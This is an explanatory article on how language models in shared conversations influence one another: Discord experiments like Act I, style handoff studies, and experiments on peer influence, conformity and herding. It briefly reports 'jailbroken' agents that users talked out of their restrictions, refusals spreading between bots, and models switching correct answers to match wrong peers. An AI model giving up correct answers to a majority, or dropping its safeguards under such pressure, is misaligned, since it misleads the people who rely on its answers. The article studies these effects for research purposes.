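# Contagion and non-independence of observations when language models read each other's outputs

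## How language models share a conversation, and why it complicates observation

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Most people use these models in conversations between one person and one model. Researchers and hobbyists have also put several models into a single conversation, often on the chat platform Discord, where the models answer one another as well as the people present. Each reply then depends on what the other models wrote before it, so a phrase, a mistaken claim or a manner of speaking can pass from one model to the next. Such a change in one model's output, caused by reading another's, is called contagion. If later messages depend on earlier ones, a hundred messages from one server may provide little more evidence about the models than one message would.

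This matters because people draw conclusions about models' characters from such conversations. They describe one model as caring or another as unstable, based on logs in which every speaker had been reading all the others.

### What a model receives before it replies

In this section, "model" means a fixed set of trained weights, the numbers set by training. A conversation does not change the weights, so a model keeps no memory from one reply to the next. The program that runs the chat therefore resends the whole conversation each time it requests a reply. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, the interface is stateless by default and the developer sends the full history with each request. OpenAI similarly describes each text request to its own interface as independent, and a developer who wants a continuing conversation appends the model's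 last output to the next request. Anthropic is also testing a feature called message threads, in which its servers store the conversation for a few minutes so that the developer needs to send only what is new. Even with this feature, the model works only from the text of the conversation.

Products that advertise a "memory" mostly work the same way, in that the program inserts stored notes before the model writes. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2: "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." The notes are ordinary text, and a mistake in them, or a claim from another model, carries over into the next day's replies.

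All of this fits into one short expression:

reply ~ p_m(· | context)

Here m is the model, and the context is everything the model receives for this reply: the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the history (earlier messages sent along with the request) and any stored memory. The expression p_m(· | context) is the model's probability distribution over possible replies, and ~ means that the reply is drawn at random from it. The same model can therefore give different replies to the same context. When the context changes, the model draws from a different distribution, even though its weights are the same. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a guide to working with language models, makes the same point about long sessions, where the accumulated context can significantly alter the type of output.

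Now let several models talk among themselves. Number the messages from 1 to n, and write r_i for message i, m_i for the model that wrote it and c_i for the context it had. The probability of the whole conversation is

P(r_1, …, r_n) = p_{m_1}(r_1 | c_1) × p_{m_2}(r_2 | c_2) × … × p_{m_n}(r_n | c_n)

This would be the product rule for independent events if no c_i contained any earlier conversation. In a shared channel, however, c_2 contains r_1, c_3 contains r_1 and r_2, and so on, so an unusual early response becomes part of the context for every response after it.

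### Base models, chat models and the form of the transcript

How others' text affects a model depends partly on the model's training. As *LLMs roleplay characters* explains, developers first train a base model on an enormous amount of Internet text until it can continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A base model has no settled voice, so if it is given half of a forum argument, it will continue the argument in the voices of the people arguing.

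A chat model is a base model with further training, typically including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* says that developers turned to this training because it was hard to get useful work out of base models, and that it rewarded models for acting out the stable, coherent personality of a helpful chatbot. A model's persona is the character it presents in its text, including its voice, role, claimed identity and attitudes. A chat model brings a default persona to the conversation, while a base model's persona comes almost entirely from the context.

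There are two common ways to show a model what others wrote. One is a running log, formatted like a play script. Each message starts with its writer's name and a colon, and the text stops just after the name of the model whose turn it is, so the model continues from there. *ChapterX*, Anima Labs' description of a bot framework for studying models on Discord, calls this prefill mode. A prefill is the opening of a model's turn that someone else has written for it. The other way is to separate messages by role. Chat interfaces label each message "user" or "assistant", and the model writes the next assistant message.

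The "user" and "assistant" roles suit a conversation between two parties. In a channel with three people and four bots, a developer has to fit seven speakers into those two roles, often by labeling the model's own earlier messages "assistant" and everyone else's, human or machine, "user". Anima Labs' *Connectome*, which documents a set of programs for long-lived agents, criticizes the way group chats have always been "squashed through the user/assistant binary", losing their structure. The institute's software tags each message with the participant's name and converts the result into whatever format a given company accepts.

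Neither form reliably identifies who wrote what. In a running log, the model's own words and those of the others appear in one stretch of text, distinguished only by names. Separate roles mark the model's own words only if the developer labels them truthfully, which the interface doesn't require. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that they can write these messages themselves.

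The choice of model can also restrict the form of the transcript. Anthropic accepts a prefill only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for all others, so a strict running log is no longer possible with its newer models. Anima Labs lists a "pseudo-prefill" format as the substitute. Anyone who compares an old Claude with a new one in the same channel may therefore also be comparing two forms of transcript.

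The log on the screen can also differ from the context the model receives, because a program may not send all of a long conversation. The sample settings for ChapterX send the 400 most recent messages, and a researcher can also set the first and last message by hand. Connectome can replace older messages with summaries that the model itself has written. An observer who finds an earlier message that seems to explain a reply therefore cannot be sure that the model received it, unless the software recorded the request, as ChapterX does.

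### Act I

The best-known of these shared conversations is Act I, a set of Discord channels that a developer known as ampdot ran in 2024. The main first-hand account is Manifund's *Act I*, a funding proposal that ampdot posted that August. In it, ampdot argues that ordinary evaluations, where a researcher asks and an assistant answers, are too contrived to resemble the settings in which AI systems will act. The proposal therefore treats people and AI agents as "coequal members". Members could write at the same time, choose whom to address, start conversations, and come and go.

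The bots included the chat models Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and two chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B: Meta's own "Instruct" version and Hermes 3. Other bots were characters that ran on the Llama base model, including a simulation of the nineteenth-century French scientist François Arago. There were enough bots to reach Discord's limit of 50 per server. Ampdot estimated that the community had roughly 20 to 30 people, three or four of whom were typically active on a given day, for hours at a stretch and in several threads at once. The models did not run unattended, so people were part of every conversation. A bot in one channel did not receive the history of other channels.

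Names in the log don't reliably show which model was writing. The proposal lists Keltham, a character from the online novel *Project Lawful*, among the base-model characters, but ampdot says in a comment below it that Keltham and another character, January, were running on Claude 3 Opus at that point. Someone who compared "Keltham" with "Opus" as two cases would have been comparing two instances of the same model, each with its own prompt and history.

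According to ampdot, some behaviors were contagious. Refusals from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were "infecting" other agents, including base models, and Gemini picked up behaviors from the base models. But some "jailbroken" agents, whose users had talked them out of their usual restrictions, reportedly became more robust to refusals after observing Sonnet's. If both reports about refusals are right, reading a refusal made some agents refuse and made others less inclined to, so the effect would be more complicated than copying.

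The bot running Llama 3.1 405B Instruct sometimes lost coherence. Ampdot writes that Arago once called on Claude 3 Opus to bring the bot back into coherence, and takes this to show that different agents can cooperate to make one another more coherent. An observer could easily go from this episode to describing Opus as by character the one who calms the others, the group's psychologist.

In another episode on the same list, the Llama bot "snap[ped] back into coherence" on its own after a run of what looked like random junk. A recovery that follows a message from Opus may therefore have happened without it. Arago also brought Opus in, so at least on this occasion Opus took the role at another speaker's request. The episodes are highlights chosen for a fundraising page. Ampdot presents them as slices of life and doesn't count how often Opus stepped in, how often it failed, or what other models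 did when someone called on them instead. The account is good evidence that the episode happened, but very weak evidence of how Claude 3 Opus behaves in general.

Work of this kind has continued at Anima Labs, a research institute founded in 2025 by Antra Tessera and Janus, the pseudonymous writer who was the most active human member of Act I. The institute studies models in Discord communities, on the view that isolated evaluations miss most of what is interesting.

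### How many observations, and of what?

A server like Act I produces a great deal of text, but it is hard to say how many independent observations that text contains. In the comments on the Manifund page, ampdot expected between 15 and 45 gigabytes of logs a day. Suppose that Sonnet refuses a request at noon and that six bots in the channel are still refusing at four o'clock, with Sonnet's message in the context of each. One could count several hundred refusals, six refusing bots, or one event with lasting effects. Counting dependent messages as if they were independent repetitions is an error that statisticians call pseudoreplication. Separate channels help somewhat, since the bots carried no history between them, but people remembered what had been funny or alarming in one channel and could try it again in the next, with the same bots and the same prompts.

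It is also unclear whether "Opus is the group's psychologist" describes Opus or that server. If it describes the model, Claude 3 Opus should show the same behavior from a fresh context and with other participants. If it describes the server, the behavior depends on having a Llama bot that breaks down, an Arago that calls for help, and an audience that enjoys the scene. It also depends on the chat history, which contains an example of Opus playing the part once it has done so.

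A similar case occurred in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models work alongside one another. Google's Gemini 2.5 began to produce despairing text about itself, and the organizers sent the other models in to give it some therapy. Carrigan reports in *When LLMs give each other therapy* that the Opus models were very helpful. This is weak evidence of a disposition particular to Opus, because the organizers had assigned the role and, as Carrigan also observes, all the Claude models tried the same approach, drawing Gemini out until it had put its assumptions into words. The behavior may reflect how Anthropic trains its models, or what any capable chat model does when someone asks it to comfort another.

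Contagion, a common cause, and drift are three distinct explanations for why models in one conversation behave alike, or why one of them changes as the conversation goes on. In contagion, one model's output changes because it has read another's. A common cause, such as the same training data or the same prompt, makes models alike without either influencing the other. Drift is a change that a model would have undergone in a long conversation even with no other model present, as its own earlier replies accumulated in the history.

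Another of ampdot's observations shows how hard these explanations can be to tell apart in practice. Bots running on the same model, especially Claude Opus, came to identify with one another as a single collective agent, although they had different names and prompts and nobody had told them that they shared a model. Identical weights are an obvious common cause, since two instances of Opus may lean toward the same kind of talk. But the bots were also reading each other, so any remark about being a single mind was in the context of every Opus bot that wrote after it. Each bot might also have drifted into talk of a larger self if it had spent the same number of hours talking only with a patient human.

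## How writing style passes from one model to another

Contagion is the easiest to test of the three explanations for why models in one conversation sound alike. A researcher can keep the model and the latest request the same, change only who wrote the earlier messages, and compare the replies. Any systematic difference must come from the earlier messages. Experiments of this kind show that a model's writing moves toward the style of the text it continues. How far it moves depends on the model and, it seems, on who the text is attributed to.

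### Why a text predictor imitates

A base model learns from documents, most of which are consistent in style. An essay that opens in long, formal sentences usually continues in them, and a forum post with three spelling mistakes in its first line will probably contain more. Earlier text is therefore evidence about the kind of document and its writer, and a model that uses this evidence predicts the next words better. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, hypothesize that models imitate because training on complete documents, often by a single author, rewards text that matches what came before. People also adapt their speech to one another, which linguists call accommodation, but they do so, often without noticing, for social ends that a language model does not have.

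The reasoning can be put as a formula, with *a* standing for a possible author:

P(next message | history) = Σ_a P(next message | a, history) × P(a | history)

The sum is over all the kinds of author that might be writing, and P(a | history) is the probability that the author is of kind a, given the earlier text. A trained model does not have to carry out this calculation, but if it predicts text well, its predictions should roughly match the result.

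Suppose there are only two possible authors, who seem equally likely at first. One uses bullet points in 80% of messages and the other in 20%. A single message with bullet points makes the first author four times as likely as the other. After four such messages the ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 to 1, and the predictor puts the probability of bullet points in the next message at almost 80%.

A chat model should be harder to sway, because its further training gives it a strong initial expectation that a helpful assistant is writing. With starting odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the author who seldom uses bullet points, the same four messages would raise the chance of another bulleted message from 20% to only about 32%. Consistent with this, Blevins and colleagues found that among sixteen models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, the chat versions generally matched their context less closely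 than the base versions.

### A conversation that changes hands

Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, measured imitation in handoffs, which are conversations that one model begins and another continues. The study was motivated by concern about fraud by companies that resell access to AI models. Such a company could start a conversation with the expensive model the customer paid for, then secretly switch to a cheaper one, whose replies might by then resemble the expensive model's.

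The conversations started from requests in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and ran for eight turns, each a user message and a reply. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the later user messages in advance, so they could not depend on the replies. In a handoff, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first four replies and another model wrote the last four. Five models took over from each of the two, making ten pairs: a cheaper model from the same company (Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and three open-weight models that Tian ran locally (Gemma 3 27B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Qwen3 32B).

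To judge whose style a reply has, Tian trained a classifier, a program that takes a text and assigns each of eleven models a probability of having written it. The classifier learned only from conversations that a single model had written throughout. Tian expresses its verdict as a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(P) = ln(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability the classifier assigns to the earlier author, Sonnet or Sol. A logit of 0 means even odds, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

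After a handoff, the fifth reply scored 6.52 logits higher for the earlier author than the same model's fifth reply in a conversation it had written from the start (95% interval 5.93 to 7.11), which multiplies the odds by about 680. Both replies come at the same point and answer the same user messages, so drift with conversation length cannot explain the difference.

Whether such a shift misleads the classifier depends on the probability it first assigned to Sonnet. The shift raises a probability of one in a thousand to about 40%, but it raises one in a million to less than one in a thousand, and the classifier still attributes the reply correctly. Detection rates therefore fell by different amounts after a handoff. With a threshold meant to flag about 5% of Sonnet's own replies by mistake, the classifier recognized 97% of DeepSeek's replies as not Sonnet's in DeepSeek's own conversations,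 and 72% after a handoff. The rate fell from 87% to 54% for Haiku and only from 100% to 96% for the open-weight models.

### What in the history carries the style

The continuing model might be copying phrases, or the earlier replies might steer it toward subject matter that the classifier associates with their author. Tian therefore altered the first four replies in several ways and left the fifth request unchanged. The table gives the effects in logits under the main classifier, a neural network, and under a simpler one that relies mainly on counts of short sequences of words and characters.

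| Change to the first four replies | Continuing models | Neural classifier | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna restates them in its own words | all | shift falls by 2.73 | falls by 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B restates them in its own words | all | shift falls by 4.33 | falls by 1.60 |
| The continuing model rewrites them in its own style | open-weight | shift falls by 3.61 | falls by 1.81 |
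| Tian strips out the markdown | cheaper model from the same company | shift falls by 4.62 | falls by 1.21 |
| A third model rewrites them in its style | all | reply moves 1.96 toward the third model | moves 1.30 toward it |

A restatement keeps the information and changes the wording. It removed between two-fifths and two-thirds of the shift measured by the neural classifier, depending on which model did the restating. Some of the remaining shift may come from features that a paraphrase preserves, such as which points a reply makes and in what order. "Style" here means whatever the classifier can detect, which may well include how a model chooses its points as well as how it phrases them.

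Rewriting the history in a third model's style is the most informative of these tests. If the shift falls when the continuing model rewrites the history in its own style, the reason may simply be that it continues more readily from text like its own. That can't explain a reply moving toward a third model that wrote neither the original history nor the reply. The content still came from Sonnet or Sol, so the third model's style must have caused the move.

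Tian estimates that 6% to 18% of all the paraphrases lose important content, based on two human judges' review of 100 of them. Leaving out the suspiciously short ones lowers the pull toward the third model from 1.96 to 1.14 logits and the own-style effect from 3.61 to 2.86, but both remain well above zero. Tian also tried, without success, to have editor models rewrite messages to match the style of three sample passages. The two source models' original messages differed by 15 to 24 logits, while the edited versions differed by at most 1.5, and many edits drifted toward the editor's own style. The 6.5-logit shift in the handoff is less than half the gap between the original messages, so the continuing model adopts some of the earlier author's style and keeps much of its own.

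Markdown, the notation for headings, bold type and bullet lists, contributes most to the style shift between models from the same company. Removing it from the history reduced the shift by 63% for Haiku and Luna but by only 23% for the open-weight models. Models from the same company may already write alike in other respects, so formatting would make up more of the remaining differences to copy.

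Verbatim copying explains little of the shift in style. Only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies also occurred in the history, and when Tian masked them, the shift stayed the same. The imitation is also specific to its source. Given only the continuing model's reply, a classifier identified which of ten candidates had written the history 30% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This is clear evidence that the history's author leaves a trace in the reply, but the trace is too weak to identify that author reliably from a single message.

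### How long the shift lasts, and which models move

In the main results, Tian reports a shift of 6.24 logits six turns after the handoff, only slightly less than the 6.52 at the start. But Tian writes in an appendix that the shift decays within one to two turns and stays above zero up to turn 12. Both can be true if the early decline is slight and then levels off, or if the two statements rest on different sets of conversations. Tian gives no turn-by-turn figures to check this. The influence probably outlasts the first reply by many turns, but its strength over that time is uncertain.

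The shift can be expected to last because the program resends the first four replies with every request. Those replies could also act indirectly, by influencing the continuing model's fifth reply, which then becomes an example for the sixth. To separate these two effects, Tian replaced the original replies after the handoff with the continuing model's own restatements. For the open-weight models, this removed most of the lasting shift, so most of it came from the earlier author's text staying in the context.

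When Tian followed the history with an unrelated task, a shift of 1.48 logits remained. DeepSeek and the cheaper same-company models accounted for most of the shift, and most of the open-weight models showed little carryover.

Tian also had ten models take over from one another and asked whether the shifts follow a simple pattern. The proposed pattern adds two terms:

shift(source, receiver) ≈ average + contagiousness(source) + susceptibility(receiver)

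A source model's contagiousness (how strongly it influences others) and a receiver's susceptibility (how easily others influence it) together explain 62% of the variance in style shifts under the neural classifier and 32% under the word-count classifier. The rest comes from the particular pairing and from noise. The explained share drops by about half when only the classifier changes, which is a reason not to treat contagiousness and susceptibility as fixed traits of a model.

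Receivers differ widely in how far their style moves. When continuing a conversation that an open-weight model had begun, Sonnet moved 3.98 logits toward that model and Sol moved 0.21, while the open-weight models moved between 6.8 and 12.9. Sonnet and Sol are both closed models, meaning that their companies do not release the weights. Tian's comparison does not show why they moved less. The cause could be their size, their training or how far their usual style is from the source's on the classifier's scale.

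Human messages in the history may weaken the effect. In a smaller test with open-weight models, Tian replaced the scripted user messages with ones written by real people. The shift kept its direction in all four pairs but shrank considerably in two of them, from 8.41 to 4.37 logits when Gemma continued for OLMo and from 8.06 to 2.35 when Mistral did.

### When the earlier author has another name

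In all of these handoffs, the continuing model received the earlier model's replies as its own previous messages. In a group chat, other models' messages usually carry their own names or the "user" label, which should make imitation weaker but not eliminate it. Messages under the model's own name are evidence of how its next message should sound, while other speakers' messages are mostly evidence of what kind of conversation it is.

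Blevins and colleagues had language models take over one speaker's part, from the sixth turn, in existing two-person dialogues from everyday conversations, film scripts and radio interviews. They compared each reply with the other speaker's latest message on length, function words (such as pronouns and articles), shared proper nouns and the proportion of new words. Depending on the measure, the models' replies matched that message more closely than a randomly chosen message did in 81% to 100% of the tests. Across all five earlier turns, however, a model's first reply generally matched those of the speaker the model had replaced more closely than those of the other speaker, as human replies do. Proper nouns were the main exception, because models tended to repeat the names in the latest message.

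Imitation across roles also turns up outside the laboratory. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, examined WildChat conversations in eight languages and asked how much likelier a reply is to contain a kind of word when the message before it does:

convergence = P(reply has it | previous message has it) − P(reply has it)

In English, ChatGPT scored 0.068 for imitating function words, about twice the users' 0.035, and 0.442 for common nouns, compared with the users' 0.141. The noun figure exaggerates stylistic imitation, since a reply to a question about a contract has to mention the contract. Function words depend less on the subject, and they show a real but small effect. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, and they were adapting to people rather than to other models.

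In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) tested whether language models adapt their grammar to each other. They gave copies of GPT-4o seventeen styles, from "poetic and evocative" to hesitant and fragmentary, and paired them as SpeakerA and SpeakerB to discuss what makes a day good. They then broke the sentences into grammatical rules. For each rule a speaker used in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether the *other* speaker had used it in the first half, so that speakers repeating themselves would not count. For comparison, they looked for the same rule in the first half of an unrelated conversation.

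A grammar rule was more likely to appear in the partner's first half of the conversation than in a stranger's. The coefficient was 0.198 for GPT-4o, which corresponds to odds about 22% higher for a rule of average frequency, and 0.228 for recorded telephone calls between people. Llama 3 8B adapted more strongly, though the paper gives its coefficient as 0.364 in the text and 0.505 in the table. The comparison with strangers guards against mistaking shared drift for adaptation, because two agents that merely slid back toward GPT-4o's default grammar would come to resemble strangers just as much. Kandra and colleagues also followed one pair of styles through about 500 conversations per model and found that the two speakers' grammar grew steadily more alike. That analysis had no comparison with strangers, so the similarity could also come from two copies of one model losing their assigned styles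 over time without influencing each other.

The nearest thing to a group chat of different models is the work of Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had seven models debate twenty controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for twenty turns. Each model argued with a copy of itself and, in separate debates, with other models. Ko and Geiping turned every message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meaning and wording close together, and compared where the debates ended. For a model A with partner B, they define the pull toward the partner as

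α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

where s_A and s_B are the final messages of A and B when each debates itself, and m_A is A's final message when it debates B. A value of 0 means that A ends up no closer to B's usual territory, and 1 means that it has moved the whole way along the line between them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.665. The figure for nano comes from debates with a single partner, GPT-4o mini from the same company, so it is weak evidence of how nano would respond to models in general. All these values are probably somewhat too high. If a model's debate with itself ends somewhere unusual, another debate by the same model will tend to end closer to its average, and part of that movement will count as movement toward the partner. Ko and Geiping also report that the partners' final messages were, on average, 23.6% closer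 together than the final messages of the same models debating themselves. This measure avoids the bias but mixes style with subject matter, since two speakers in one debate are still discussing the same thing at the end.

Particular habits are better evidence of influence. Models that debated Haiku began to use more boldface and to mention being an AI, even if they rarely or never did so when debating themselves. They also commented more on the conversation itself. Some of that commentary is ordinary politeness, since a speaker who is told that the debate has become too agreeable will probably respond to the remark, but politeness doesn't explain the boldface. Qwen 3.5 also influenced Gemini, whose replies became more appreciative.

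Style therefore crosses from one named speaker to another. None of these studies uses Tian's classifier on a history in which the earlier author has a different name, so the figure of 6.52 logits cannot be applied to a Discord channel. The comparison of roles by Blevins and colleagues suggests that the effect would be smaller there, except in a channel whose software mislabels other speakers' messages as the model's own, which would nearly recreate Tian's handoff.

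### Two models in a loop

Two models can also become more alike without either adopting the other's style. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, continue each other's latest output for 25 turns. They gave the models no instructions and capped each output at 50 tokens. The opening sentences came from encyclopedia entries, news reports, scientific papers, novels and GPT-4o. In 35 of 50 runs, the conversation fell into a loop of identical or similar text. One conversation began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended with repeated sentences about liking to go to the local pharmacy, the local post office and the local bank.

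For one model to adopt another's style, the source must have a style that it shows when writing alone and keeps during the conversation, and the receiver must move toward it. Maiti and colleagues did not record how either model writes alone, and nothing suggests that the sentences about local shops were typical of either one. They measured the distance between each output and the one before it. This distance falls when Llama moves toward Mistral, when Mistral moves toward Llama, and when both converge on a style that neither would normally use.

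The setup also makes loops more likely. Each model received only the latest output, so once a model produced a near-copy of its input, the next model received almost the same text, without the earlier outputs that would have shown the repetition. Models in a shared channel usually receive a much longer history, so the rate of 35 in 50 may not apply to them.

Copies of a single model can also fall into loops when they talk to each other. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), groups of three copies of one model also collapsed into a narrow range of meanings when they talked for 200 rounds without a task. Kandra and colleagues had to discard twelve of their 136 GPT-4o conversations because the speakers ended up exchanging endless farewells or affirmations. In Ko and Geiping's debates, GPT-4o mini arguing with itself drifted into repeatedly complimenting its partner's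 commitment. When two different models fall into a loop, the most likely explanation is that they share a weakness and their conversation lets it develop.

### Does the stronger persona pull harder?

Unlike mutual collapse, the adoption of a voice should change one model's usual style while leaving the other's largely intact. *Who Picks Up Whose Voice* (2026), a short essay, speculates that an instance with a thin, generic system prompt takes its tone from the conversation, while a detailed persona prompt, with its own vocabulary and a list of habits to avoid, keeps an instance's style stable. If so, between two models of similar ability, the one with the less detailed prompt would move toward the other's style.

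The guess fits the account of imitation as inference about an author, because a long persona prompt is further evidence about who is writing. It should work like the 1,000-to-1 starting odds in the bullet-point example. None of the published studies covered here has tested the guess. The essay proposes giving two instances of one model prompts of different length and detail, letting them talk, and measuring how far each moves from its initial style. Using one model for both removes differences in training, which would otherwise be hard to separate from the effect of the prompt.

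Prompt strength can't fully explain which model influences the other. Ko and Geiping's debaters had equally short instructions that differed only in the side to argue, yet Haiku influenced its partners more than most of them influenced it. In Tian's handoffs, Sol hardly moved toward open-weight models, although it had no elaborate persona that might have kept it from changing. The essay's argument against another explanation, that the more capable model influences the weaker one, is also weak. It relies partly on the claim that users adapt to a language model while the model barely adapts to them, which the essay attributes to Blevins and colleagues. But Blevins and colleagues found that models adapt strongly, and they did not study how users respond.

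The proposed experiment would need one more comparison, because an instance with a thin prompt may drift in style on its own, and the essay's measure would count this as susceptibility. A researcher could run each instance with a copy of itself for the same number of turns, then check whether the thinly prompted instance moves further toward the other instance's style in the mixed conversation than it does with its copy.

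## How claims and opinions spread among models

A model that copies another's use of bullet points changes only how it writes. Copied claims matter more, because people often treat agreement among several models as a sign that an answer is right. If one model has merely copied its answer from another, its agreement adds no evidence. Accepting a claim can still be sensible, because the other model's message may contain a good argument. The basic experiment compares the answer a model gives alone with the one it gives after reading someone else's.

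### One dissenting message

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, ran this experiment with seven open-weight models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether a statement was positive or negative, whether a remark was sarcastic, and whether the answer to a commonsense question was yes or no. Each model first answered every item ten times alone. When two models disagreed on an item, the researchers showed one of them, the judge, its own earlier answer alongside the answer and explanation of the other, the peer, and asked the judge again.

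For an answer y, the peer's influence is a change in probability:

shift(y) = P(judge answers y | peer argued for y) − P(judge answers y alone)

Suppose a judge labels a remark sarcastic in 2 of 10 tries on its own, and in 9 of 10 after a peer has argued that it is. The shift is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Laustsen and colleagues combine such shifts into a score from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the judge always switches). They count negative shifts separately as backfiring, because the judge gives its own answer more often after reading the objection.

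Most pairs of large models scored above 0.5, so one message was often enough to overturn a decision. Backfiring occurred in roughly 7% to 15% of exchanges, depending on the task. Susceptibility varied more than persuasiveness across models and tasks (standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10), so the outcome depended more on the model receiving the message than on the model sending it.

Judges that answered more consistently when asked repeatedly tended to be more susceptible to a peer's argument (rank correlation 0.61). Gemma 3 27B was consistent on nearly all the sarcasm items and was also the most susceptible judge, with a score of 0.89. It had given the same one of the two labels to 92% of the remarks every time, although the correct labels were split about evenly. Its consistency probably reflected a fixed bias toward that label, which gave it no particular reason to reject a peer's argument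 for the other.

Model size didn't reliably predict influence either. Larger models were more persuasive on average, but mostly because they scored higher when paired with copies of themselves. When Gemma or Llama models of different sizes were paired, the smaller model had at least as much influence as the larger one, but small Qwen models had little effect on large ones.

How much one model influences another can depend heavily on what else is in the context. When Laustsen and colleagues removed Qwen 2.5 72B's own earlier answer from the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B's influence on it rose from 0.13 to 0.76. Llama's susceptibility to Qwen stayed at 0.53 after the same change. Some models apparently stick to their earlier answers when they can see them, but a bot that joins a channel after the others have spoken has no earlier answer to stick to. The researchers also swapped the answers and explanations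 of Llama and GPT-OSS 20B, so that each model saw its own presented as the peer's. When presented as a peer's message, GPT-OSS's explanations moved both models further than Llama's did, which suggests that the content mattered more than the name attached to it.

### Following a majority

In a channel with several bots, a model often reads more than one opposing message. Psychologists have studied this situation in people since Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, in which participants went along with a unanimous wrong group in about 32% of the critical trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) compares models with that figure. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced BenchForm, an early conformity benchmark for language models, which placed one model among six others. In one version of the test, Llama 3 70B conformed 69.9% of the time against a majority of six and 32.6% against a majority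 of three. A single dissenter did not always reduce conformity, and Qwen2 72B conformed more often when one of the six disagreed with the rest.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models on questions with known answers. They then asked each model the questions it had answered correctly alone again, adding a claim that other models had given a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often the models switched to that wrong answer.

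| What the model read | General knowledge | Difficult science | Recall of single facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who sound certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers who give a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at correct answers that models had kept after seeing one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on general knowledge and 34.4% on science. More accurate models conformed less, but size made no difference between 14 and 70 billion weights. Conformity was highest for facts such as numbers and dates, which a model has to recall because it cannot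 work them out.

Resisting a majority can be a mistake, because the majority may be right. Instructions that made models keep more of their correct answers also made them reject more corrections. Only step-by-step reasoning made models better at both keeping correct answers and accepting corrections, and only on questions whose answers they could reliably derive.

The largest groups come from an experiment with no right answer at all. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026, gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, named by letters. One agent at a time received a list of all the others with their opinions, but not its own, and chose which to support. Nobody told the agents to agree. The researchers describe the balance of opinion by m, the difference between the two camps divided by the size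 of the group, and found that nearly every model followed the same curve:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

P(m) is the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion, and β, the majority force, measures how strongly it follows the majority. If 50 agents split 30 to 20 in favor of the first opinion, m = (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. With β = 0, the next agent picks at random. With β = 1, it joins the majority about 60% of the time, which matches the majority's current share. With β = 3, it joins 77% of the time, and the lead tends to grow.

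For everyone to agree within a reasonable time, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Since β usually falls as groups grow, most models have a maximum group size for reaching agreement in that time. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

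More capable models thus followed the majority more strongly here, whereas in Hussain and Nielbo's tests the more accurate ones followed it less. The two results are compatible, because a model that knows the answer can weigh it against the majority, but an agent choosing between two letters has only the list of other agents' choices. De Marzo described this two-letter setup to Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues from a reanalysis that the limit on group size reflects how well a model can detect a narrow majority in a long list. If so, the stronger models may have followed the majority more because they read the list better.

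### How early choices decide later ones

In a real channel, the majority opinion is a product of earlier influence. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* with thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent chose four of 48 newly written songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents had no information about the others. The agents in sixteen more groups of 720 saw how many recommendations each song had already received. In eight of these sixteen groups, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

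Without the counts, two random halves of a group recommended almost the same songs in the same proportions, but with the counts, groups with the same model and songs ended up with different hits. For all thirteen models, in the groups with ordered lists, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to the independent agents did. Someone who saw only one such group could easily have mistaken the effect of chance early choices for a preference of the model.

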